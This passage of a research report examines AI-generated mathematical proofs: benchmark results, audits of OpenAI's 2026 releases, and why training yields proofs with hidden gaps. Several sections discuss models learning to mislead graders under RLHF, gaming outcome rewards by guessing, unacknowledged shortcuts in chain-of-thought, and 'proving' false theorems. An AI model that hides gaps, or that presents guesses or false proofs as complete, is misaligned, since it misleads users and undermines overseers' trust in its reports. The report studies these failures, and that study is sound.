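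The solutions were weaker in writing and citation than in correctness. Reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, so at least three of its seven correct solutions had inadequate citations. ProofCouncil had adequate citations in seven of ten. In June, referees had flagged reference problems in at least eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions. The improvement since then fits First Proof's view that frontier models now cite much better. Even ProofCouncil received a negative average score for exposition on a third of its solutions.

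First Proof did not repeat its June remark about proofs that were meticulous in routine parts but glossed over hard steps when it announced these results. Its headline scores can't show whether that pattern has faded. A low exposition score may reflect a compressed crucial step, but it may equally reflect bad notation or poor organisation, and a correct solution can still depend on steps that only a few specialists could complete.

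According to the announcement, ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. ProofCouncil has six passes in the June verdicts, so its recorded gain is three rather than two, possibly because of how the problem it lost to server errors is counted. The OpenAI model's count rose from five to seven. A system with a fixed 60% chance of solving each problem would have scores that differ by two or more between two batches of ten about half the time. The problems and the scoring also changed, so although the improvement is plausible, these two counts are weak evidence for its size.

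The fall in cost is more striking. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36, against $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June, and the cost of ProofCouncil fell from about $3,200 to $1,888. The new total works out to about $210 for each correct solution, compared with about $5 for GPT-6 Astra alone, so the last few problems were by far the most expensive.

### OpenAI's releases of August and October 2026

First Proof fixed its problems in advance and published every answer. When a company announces that its model has solved open problems, it usually reports only the successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), citing a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, describes such announcements as "a numerator without a denominator", meaning that they leave out how many problems the model attempted.

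Their own benchmark consists of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a system must settle each one with a Lean proof on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the four other systems solved none. Because the proofs are in Lean, this score counts only complete ones, and it doesn't measure how often an attempt failed because of a single gap.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote Lean proofs of the main results. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reports on individual chapters of that release and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result.

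The most serious reservation concerns Chapter 8, which proves the inequality in Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a limit on the volume of certain convex shapes. Neither of its two reviewers found an error, but one asked for major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to check independently. The Lean proof establishes the result, but it does not supply the argument this reviewer needed to follow the prose. If other specialists could not fill in those steps either, the written proof has a gap even though the theorem is true.

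In a milder case, Chapter 10 calls an optimisation "direct" without showing the steps. Sienicki and Sienicki class this as an omission that a reader can recover. They also describe a false alarm, which shows that reported errors in AI proofs need checking too. A reviewer of Chapter 6 thought a lemma had success and failure the wrong way round. The criticism was reasonable given the formula the reviewer saw, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

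This audit is limited because three of the ten chapters had only one report, and several reviewers said they had left parts of the argument unchecked. People also helped write the manuscripts, so some of the compressed steps may be theirs rather than the model's.

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, was far larger, with 722 preprints organised into 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the release covers roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results, or about 156.

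OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 preprints for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics. If each repair concerned a single preprint, withdrawals and repairs together affected 2.4% of the preprints.

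That percentage is a minimum because readers had had only four days to check the papers. One paper, which proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, is 199 pages long, although it also has a Lean proof. An error in one paper could also affect others. For example, a 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has solutions, depends on two other new results in the release.

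The success rate was about 9% on roughly 4,000 problems, but the gap rate can't be calculated from these figures. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the other 3,600 or so attempts ended in an openly partial result and how many produced a proof that looked complete but failed OpenAI's checks.

### How often human papers are wrong

Human mathematicians make mistakes too, and AI models can now look for them in bulk. Tim Gehrunger, who leads the ProofCouncil team, describes one such search in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of online preprints and look for explicit counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and classified by severity.

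The first sample contained 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026:

- about 6% had a major error, which means that a central claim needs reworking;
- 30% had a minor error with a simple repair;
- 28% had a statement whose intention was clear but which failed literally in an edge case;
- in 36% the model found no counterexample.

Among 137 papers from August and September 2026, the share with major errors fell to 1.5%, or two papers. At the earlier rate, about eight would have had them, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gehrunger favors the explanation that authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. Alternatively, more of the recent papers may contain AI-generated arguments, in which a model may have more trouble finding errors. More than a quarter of the papers from those two months acknowledged some use of AI, so the later sample is no longer purely human work.

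The 6% figure counts only papers whose main theorem is false, as shown by a counterexample. It misses proofs that skip a crucial step but still arrive at a true theorem, as in the earlier example with √n. The share of human papers with a gap somewhere in the argument is therefore probably higher than 6%, but the study doesn't show by how much.

The human figure is also a poor comparison for First Proof's failure rates, because mathematicians choose which theorems to announce and usually abandon or postpone those they can't prove, whereas most First Proof systems submitted something on every problem. OpenAI's October release is the closer comparison, because the company also chose what to publish. But the 2.4% figure comes from four days of corrections and the 6% figure from a systematic search by a strong model, so a fair comparison would require the same search on both sets of papers.

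## Why does training produce proofs with gaps?

Developers first train a reasoning model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, including published mathematics. They often then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at each problem, and a program or another model gives each attempt a number called a reward. An update then makes the model more likely to write text like the higher-scoring attempts.

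Gaps could enter at any of these stages, or the missing step could be too hard for the model. The four main explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where gaps should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward: training pays only for the final answer | On steps that the model doesn't need to find the answer | Rewarding the written argument |
| Imitation: the model copies phrases such as "by a standard argument" | Where mathematicians also abbreviate | Training on proofs that write the steps out |
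| Learned persuasion: training pays for whatever convinces the grader | Where the grader can't check the step | More thorough graders |
| Inability: the model can't do the step | On the hardest steps | A stronger model, or more attempts |

All four explanations can be true at once. A model that can't prove a lemma may fill the gap with a phrase common in its training text, and it will keep doing so if no reward ever depends on whether the lemma is proved.

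### Rewarding only the final answer

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward, for a problem x and a response y, as

R(x, y) = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

A proof reward depends instead on how a judge rates the written argument. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the IneqMath inequality with best constant 3√2/2, and the judge gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with a minor error, and 0 for anything worse. GRPO, a common training method, compares each reward with the average for the same problem and makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

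| Attempt | Outcome reward | Minus average | Proof reward | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proves the bound with the three arrows and answers 3√2/2 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.625 |
| Tries only a = b = c = 1/2 and answers 3√2/2 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Gives the arrow proof, miscopies the last line and answers 3/2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| Guesses 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.375 |

Outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it reinforces a lucky guess as much as a correct proof, and it discourages a nearly perfect proof that ends in a wrong answer as much as a wild guess that misses. Guessing can even earn a higher average reward. If long arguments end in a slip or hit the length limit 30% of the time, while setting the variables equal gives the right constant 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.7 for arguing and 0.9 for guessing. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes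 the same pressure towards skipped steps and internal shortcuts.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) add in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that many theorems have no final answer to check. A model trained only on outcome reward therefore gets no practice at proving them.

Correct answers with flawed reasoning are common enough to matter. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that in a sample of 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model, a Claude model acting as judge found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of those with the correct answer. Outcome reward would give these flawed responses full marks.

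In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 people judge 5,062 proofs by six models. The judges, who had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it, accepted 43% of the proofs. The corpus includes 112 problems from competitions that normally check only the answer. For these, the team measured the difference between a right answer and a valid proof by taking the responses with the right answer and checking whether the argument was also valid.

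Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%. If o3's drop is in percentage points, it answered about 89% of the problems correctly, and about a third of those answers came without a valid proof.

Outcome reward predicts such a difference, but so do the other explanations. The corpus doesn't show whether a model chose to skip a step or couldn't do it, because the grading rules treat both cases alike. As the prompt warned the models, if a proof calls a step trivial and the reason isn't immediately obvious, the judges assume that the model doesn't know how to derive it.

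Two other observations fit outcome reward better. The first is Grok 3 Mini's attempted proof that certain lines in any acute triangle meet on its inscribed circle. The model checked the equilateral case and a few numerical examples, attributed the mismatches to "rounding errors", and then asserted the general result. Testing examples is a good way to find a final answer, but this problem required a proof instead.

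The other concerns admissions of failure. The prompt said that stating uncertainty was much better than an incorrect claim, yet only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem. Under outcome reward, an admission always earns 0, while a guess sometimes earns 1. However, o3 wrote all but five of the admissions and also had the lowest proof accuracy of the three models with similar answers. A model can evidently admit failure more often than others and still give many right answers without a valid proof.

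### Copying the phrases of published proofs

A mathematician who writes "by a standard argument" has usually checked that argument mentally or in conversation, but the published text contains only the phrase and the conclusion. A model trained to predict that text can learn that the phrase often precedes a conclusion without learning when the phrase is justified.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because researchers rarely control what a large model is trained on. In one case, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited problem G8 from the 2004 IMO shortlist, a geometry problem, in more than 15 solutions, often in proofs that had nothing to do with geometry. One such proof was about contestants moving forward in a restaurant queue. The model had just derived an equation that reduced to an identity, wrote that this didn't help, and then cited "the argument from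 the ISL 2004 G8 solution notes".

The citations consistently came where the model appeared to be stuck. Imitation can explain the form of the sentence, but its position suggests that the model also lacked the next step. No other model in the corpus showed this pattern.

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on about 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, a model more than a hundred times larger. No training example exceeded 45,000 tokens, but the fine-tuned model sometimes wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when its proof was wrong, repeating itself or rambling until it reached its length limit. They conclude that it had often learned the superficial form of a long proof rather than the reasoning.

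The experiment shows that a model can learn what a careful proof looks like without learning to write one. It doesn't directly explain why models abbreviate steps, because the fault there was too much text.

### Convincing a grader who can't check

People can also supply the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate responses, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. If the raters miss an error, a flawed response that looks right gets as high a reward as a correct one.

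*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models, now obsolete. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After the models were trained with RLHF, evaluators approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of their responses, depending on the setup, although correctness barely changed.

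The evaluators also accepted more wrong responses. Their false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering setup and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. After training, the question-answering model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programming model wrote less readable code that still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

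A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. It found that the original study's code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the question-answering examples lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. The reward model was not given the passages.

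The critics reran one of the three setups with the full passages, a newer base model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the original effect still didn't return, so that effect must have depended on something besides the missing text. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they still consider the general risk plausible.

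The critique leaves little support for the claim that standard RLHF reliably makes models misleading. But the faulty setup resembles grading a difficult proof, because a reward model without the passage and a grader who can't follow the hardest step can both score an argument only on how it sounds. This is only an analogy, since neither study tested mathematics.

### Steps the model can't do

First Proof's referees described proofs that explain routine steps in full but give hard ones only a phrase. The simplest explanation is that the models can't prove the hard steps. Dekoninck and colleagues also found more invalid proofs on harder problems, even among responses with the right answer. However, rewarding models for correct final answers could produce the same trend if the answers to harder problems are easier to guess than to prove.

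A model that fails to prove a statement once may still be able to prove it. On a set of hard competition problems, an average attempt by o4-mini was correct 26% of the time. When the model wrote eight proofs of each problem and picked one by comparing them in pairs, its pick was correct 47% of the time. It must therefore have written at least one correct proof for at least 47% of the problems, so many of its failures were on problems it could solve. These results don't show whether it could solve the others.

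Reinforcement learning has a related limit. If every attempt at a problem scores 0, none beats the average, so GRPO has nothing to strengthen. A better reward can make a rare good step common, but it can't directly teach a step the model never produces.

### Rewarding individual steps

Scoring each step is a natural remedy, but it can still give a nearly full reward to a proof whose conclusion has no support. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* defines its process reward as the number of correct steps divided by the total number. A proof with 19 sound routine steps and one unsupported crucial step therefore scores 19/20, or 0.95, and omitting the crucial step altogether raises the score to 19/19.

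The models that score steps can also be wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward fluent but incorrect solutions. Its method therefore ties the step scores to whether the final answer is right, which limits it to problems with a checkable answer. *Beyond Correctness* uses step scores more cautiously, to filter responses that already have the right answer. Dropping the lower-scoring half removed 65.88% of the responses with flawed reasoning. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead bases its step-by-step supervision on Lean, where correctness doesn't depend on how fluent a step is.

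### Rewarding the whole proof: DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, by rewarding complete arguments. Shao and colleagues first needed a verifier, a model that judges proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing reasoning model draft proofs. These tended to be short and full of errors, so they prompted the model to revise them over several rounds.

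Mathematical experts scored a sample of the results. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap got 0. A proof that cited a paper still had to prove the cited result to earn full marks. This rule is much stricter than ordinary mathematical practice, but it removes the reward for a common way of hiding gaps.

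The verifier had to list a proof's faults and then predict the expert's score. If the expert gave s and the verifier predicted s′, its reward was

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Predicting 0.5 for a proof that deserved 0 therefore earned 0.5. But a verifier could also earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. To close this loophole, the team trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, on experts' assessments of the verifier's reports. It checked whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. The verifier's reward became

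R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's mark and R_format is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier itself measured that quality, so the improvement is not independent evidence.

The verifier could now supply the reward for a proof-writing model, the generator. At first, the generator's reward was just the verifier's score. When asked to assess its own proof in the same response, though, the generator tended to call it correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

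R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), with R_Z = R_score × R_meta.

Here R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is high if the generator's rating of its own proof agrees with the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts the generator's reasons for that rating. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 1. A proof with a critical gap gets 0 if the generator rates it complete, and up to 0.24 if the generator describes the gap accurately.

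A short calculation shows how much this depends on the verifier. Suppose the generator can't close a critical gap, and the verifier misses it with probability q. For simplicity, assume the verifier gives only scores of 0 or 1 and the meta-verifier always gives full marks.

- If the generator calls the proof complete, it earns 1 when the verifier overlooks the gap and 0 when it doesn't. The average is q.
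- If it admits the gap and rates the proof 0, it earns 0.76 when the verifier overlooks the gap, because its rating then disagrees with the verifier's. Otherwise it earns 0.24. The average is 0.24 + 0.52q.

The false claim gets a higher expected reward only when q is greater than 1/2. This threshold is the same for any positive weights that add up to 1. The model therefore has an incentive to be honest only while the verifier catches more than half of such gaps.

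As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. For each new proof, the team collected many verifier reports and used meta-verification to check the reported faults. If enough of the lowest-scoring reports held up, the proof got that low score as its label. If no reported fault held up, the label was 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

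The finished model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts assessed these proofs, so the scores don't come from the verifier. But the results relied on a large search, which started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 reports on each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

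DeepSeekMath-V2 also outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems without revising its proofs, but the verifier used to train it graded those results. Neither comparison includes a matched model trained only on outcome reward. The results therefore show that training with proof rewards can produce a strong proof writer, but not how much of the model's success came from the change of reward.

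### What its successors add

*QED-Nano* (April 2026) comes closer to a controlled test because Qu and colleagues report scores for the same small model before and after each stage of training. The first stage was the fine-tuning on DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, including incorrect ones. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the reward was a model judge's score out of 7 for each proof, based on a marking scheme for that problem. One scheme gave 4 of the 7 points for showing that a sequence is bounded, so a proof that skipped this step could earn at most 3.

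| Stage | IMO-ProofBench (proofs) | ProofBench (proofs) | IMO-AnswerBench (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After proof reward | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Training the model to imitate examples nearly doubled the first proof score but barely changed final-answer accuracy. This is hard to explain if the original model wrote bad proofs only because it was unable to write better ones. However, the examples may also have taught it techniques that matter only for proofs, and it wrote at much greater length after the training.

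An evaluator on the team read some of the original model's proofs, found circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, and attributed them to too much training on final answers. The results of the first stage are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm it, because that stage changed the examples and not the reward. They support the imitation explanation at least as well, since better examples led to better proofs.

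The proof reward raised the ProofBench score by another 11.6 points, but it raised the IMO-ProofBench score by only 0.5, well within the uncertainty. Final-answer accuracy rose by 10 points, even though this stage included no answer-only problems. The model had apparently become better at solving problems, so a stronger incentive to write steps out can't be the only reason its proofs improved.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, applied a similar method to Nemotron 3 Ultra, a much larger model from NVIDIA. They largely kept DeepSeekMath-V2's reward but dropped the self-assessment term by changing the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0. With those weights, admitting a gap and denying it would earn the same reward in the calculation above.

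On 30 test problems, the version trained with this reward scored 180 out of 210, against 162 for the original model with the same search procedure. A jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic graded the answers. At IMO 2026, official graders gave a combination of the original model and two specially trained versions 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

Qu and colleagues removed problems on which every attempt failed, and Moshkov and colleagues kept only those that Nemotron solved in one to three of four attempts. Their results therefore apply mainly to steps within the model's reach. Extra computation sometimes helps with steps beyond it. After the IMO deadline, the Nemotron system kept working on Problem 6, on which it had earned one point. More than eight hours into the search, it found a better solution, which independent mathematicians gave 4 out of 7, but it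 never improved on Problem 3.

A model rewarded for its proofs can still learn to write persuasive but wrong ones, because a model judge can also accept a bad argument. In the test on 30 problems, the Nemotron system accepted 25 proofs. The jury gave full marks to 23 of them and 0 to one of the other two. That proof relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample refutes its answer. Three versions of Nemotron had each judged it eight times and given it full marks every time. If verdicts like these served as rewards, training would reinforce the false step.

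Judges from different companies can share such errors. At the IMO, the system's internal verifier and the outside jury both estimated about 32 points, two more than the official score. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot", although two points on two problems are weak evidence.

The human evaluator for *QED-Nano* looked for proofs written to fool the model grader and found no clear sign of them. The model grader was sometimes slightly more generous than the evaluator. Their one large disagreement was over a long calculation for an IMO 2025 problem, which the evaluator rejected for an algebraic error and too many gaps.

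These experiments suggest that inability isn't the only cause of gaps, but they can't show how much is due to outcome reward and how much to imitation. Measuring that would require training two copies of one model on the same problems, one with outcome reward and the other with proof reward, and having referees count the gaps without knowing which copy wrote which proof. Even this wouldn't answer the question for the leading commercial models, because their developers have largely kept the training methods secret, as Qu and colleagues point out.

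## Does a model know when it has skipped a step?

If a model can do a step but training has removed the incentive to write it out, asking for the step in the prompt may be enough to get it. If the model can't do the step, prompt wording can at best get it to report the gap, and only if it can detect the gap.

In practice, researchers count a model as detecting a gap if it identifies the gap in its reasoning trace or in reply to a direct question.

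| Possibility | Typical sign | What a prompt could do |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't see the gap | It accepts the step even when asked to check it | Very little |
| The model sees the gap only when asked | It writes the step without comment, then rejects it in a separate check | Ask for the check |
| The model sees the gap and doesn't say so | The trace notes a problem that the final proof leaves out | Ask it to report problems |

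### Shortcuts in answers to Putnam problems

One problem in the 2024 Putnam competition was to find all positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. There is a solution for n = 1, because a = 1, b = 2, c = 2 makes both sides 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, tried the same three numbers for n = 2 and found they failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2. The final answer, n = 1, is correct, but the response contains no such examination. In a new chat, the same model agreed that the step was an obviously invalid deduction.

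The missing argument is short. Suppose there is a solution with n ≥ 3. Since 2aⁿ and 4cⁿ are even, b is even. That makes 3bⁿ divisible by 8, so 2aⁿ is divisible by 4 and a is even. The left side is then divisible by 8, so c is even. Halving all three numbers gives a smaller solution, and this can't continue forever with positive whole numbers. For n = 2, the same idea works with division by 3. When divided by 3, 2a² leaves remainder 0 or 2 and 4c² leaves 0 or 1, so a and c must both be multiples of 3, and then b must be as well.

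The example comes from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), which looked for responses that reach the right answer through clearly illogical steps without acknowledging them. The researchers gave six models 215 past Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess, and discarded responses with wrong answers because these were more likely to contain ordinary mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, including whether the answer depended on the step, whether the deduction was obviously invalid, and whether the response later took it back. If all eight answers fitted the pattern of an unacknowledged shortcut, a person reviewed the response.

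The confirmed shortcuts include plain errors as well as gaps. In one response, Claude 3.7 Sonnet summed 2 + 4 + 8 + … to −2, using a formula that holds only when the terms shrink. It still reached the correct answer of 17/21.

Arcuschin and colleagues had each model judge its own responses in a separate chat to find out whether it could recognise these steps as illogical. The last two columns of the table count individual steps, and a response can contain more than one faulty step.

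| Model | Correct answers with a confirmed shortcut | Confirmed faulty steps it flagged | Other steps it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 69 | 17 of 21 | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 5 of 114 | 6 of 10 | 4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 of 172 | 3 of 3 | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 of 81 | 0 of 4 | 3% |
| Qwen 72B | 10 of 41 | 3 of 14 | 2% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 1 of 115 | 0 of 1 | 4% |

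The published shortcut rates range from 1.16% for DeepSeek R1 to 18.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode. (The published rates for Qwen 72B and QwQ, 8.70% and 2.44%, appear to be each model's shortcuts divided by the other's correct answers. The counts in the table give corrected rates of about 24% and 1%.) In all three pairs, the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts. The samples are small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 18.84% runs from 10% to 29%.

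When asked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged most of its confirmed faulty steps and few of the others. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models are aware of their logic errors, but this goes further than the evidence, because a model that rejects a step in a fresh chat may not have detected the error while writing it. The selection of cases also favoured Claude. Its own reasoning mode chose the candidates for human review, so errors that no version of Claude could detect were unlikely to be included.

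Asking for a check also produces many false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 88 other steps along with the 17 confirmed ones, so about one flag in six was a confirmed shortcut. Some of the 88 may be real faults that didn't meet all eight criteria.

The shortcuts recur on the same problems. Arcuschin and colleagues generated 26 new responses to the 13 questions on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken a shortcut, and 17 (65%) contained one. They compare this with the original rate of 18.8%, but that rate covers only correct answers. Among the 13 new responses with correct answers, five (38%) had a shortcut. This is about twice the original rate, though the sample is small.

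### Judging its own proofs and those of other models

A model might miss a gap in its proof because it favours its own work, or because it can't find such a gap in anyone's work. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models from the first half of 2025 judge proofs written by all four, and compared the models' verdicts with human labels. The right-hand column is a simple average over the other three models' proofs.

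| Judge | Accuracy on its own proofs | Accuracy on the others' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 80.3% |

Three of the four did worst on their own proofs, which Dekoninck and colleagues take as a sign that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. But the whole test set had only 292 proofs, so some of these differences may be chance. Accuracy also falls when a judge wrongly rejects a valid proof, so the table doesn't measure leniency directly.

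Newer results suggest that general leniency matters more than self-preference. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the MathArena project, reports scores for proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Three models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed the grades.

| Proofs by | Score after human review | Gemini 3.1 Pro's score | Claude Opus 4.6's score | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
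| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

Gemini overrated its own proofs by 11.3 points and Claude's by 19.1, while Claude overrated its own by 11.9 and Gemini's by 6.0. Claude's proofs had lost twice as many points as Gemini's, which left more room for overrating. As a share of the points lost, Claude's overrating was almost the same for both sets, at 22% for its own proofs and 23% for Gemini's. Gemini's was 44% for its own and 36% for Claude's, which is a modest sign of self-preference, though the contest had only six problems.

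*QEDBENCH* tested whether judges favored proofs by models from their own family, adjusting for the human score, the judge's usual strictness and the individual proof. Gemini judges added 0.0332 to the scores of proofs by Gemini models. The effect for Claude was indistinguishable from zero, and DeepSeek judges were very slightly harsher on their own family. All these effects were small compared with the judges' general tendency to inflate grades.

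There is therefore good evidence that models from 2025 and early 2026 often missed flaws even when asked to look for them, and that having a different model check the proof didn't reliably solve this. Not every model had this weakness, since GPT-5.4's scores for the other two models exactly matched the human-reviewed scores. However, its own proofs contained too few flaws to show how well it detects its own. Training can also affect self-assessment. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, was rewarded partly for rating its own proofs accurately.

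### Proving false theorems

A false theorem has no valid proof, so anything that looks like a complete proof of one must contain a gap or an error. This makes false theorems a convenient test, because a grader only has to check whether the model presents its answer as a complete proof.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) contains 504 false theorems built from that year's competition problems. GPT-5-mini used each problem's solution to write a plausible but false version, and an IMO medallist refined the results and removed poor ones. One original problem asks for all functions f, defined on very large whole numbers, that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The false version asks for a proof that a nonzero solution exists.

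Ten models received the false theorems with no hint that anything was wrong. GPT-5 "proved" 29.0% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.5%, o4-mini 46.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.2%. A model judge, which agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample, classified the responses.

Some of these failures came from models that could do the underlying mathematics. GPT-5 "proved" the false versions of 21.5% of the proof problems whose true versions it had solved, compared with 47.7% of those it hadn't. A proof of the true theorem would usually have been enough to refute the false one, so lack of ability explains only part of the problem. The split between solved and unsolved problems is imperfect, though, because a small model graded the solutions and made some mistakes.

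An instruction to check the statement before proving it lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1 percentage points, to about 36%, the largest improvement among the models tested. But the gains came mainly from responses in which the model proved the original theorem without explicitly saying that the user's version was wrong. The user could therefore still believe the false theorem.

Other measures helped less. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on about 13,000 examples, most of which showed how to handle a false statement, lowered its rate from 55.6% to 51.0%. Repeated self-checking lowered it by 12.5 points. Choosing among answers by the model's stated confidence made little difference. Petrov and colleagues also edited conversations so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself, which raised the rate by up to 15.6 points.

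*Beyond Benchmarks* repeats the test on research mathematics with 2026 models. Its false statements contradict results in the abstracts of recent papers, and the prompt is "Try to prove the following statement". A response gets full marks if it rejects the statement or admits that it has no proof, and usually half marks if it repairs the statement without saying so. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. GPT-5.4 had scored 95.2% on the olympiad proofs, so skill at proving true theorems evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will reject false ones. Performance on false statements can change quickly between versions, as GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.4.

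A follow-up experiment on 56 of the problems comes closest to separating what a model can recognise from what it reports without being asked. Instead of writing proofs, three models judged whether the original and altered versions of each statement were true or false. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 60.7% of the false statements, although it had scored only 13.8% on them when told to prove them.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing alone would get half of the true-or-false questions right. Suppose a model recognises a share d of the statements, equally often for true and false ones, and guesses the rest. Even if its guesses lean towards "true", what it gains on true statements it loses on false ones, so its overall accuracy is

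d + (1 − d)/2.

Gemini's overall accuracy was 71.0%, which gives d = 0.42. By this rough estimate, it recognised about 42% of the false statements when asked, around three times its score when told to prove them. GLM 5.1, an open model, had an accuracy of 56.3%, which gives d = 0.13, almost the same as its score of 12.1% when told to prove the statements. Step 3.5 Flash was right less than half the time, so its answers show no sign that it recognised the false statements.

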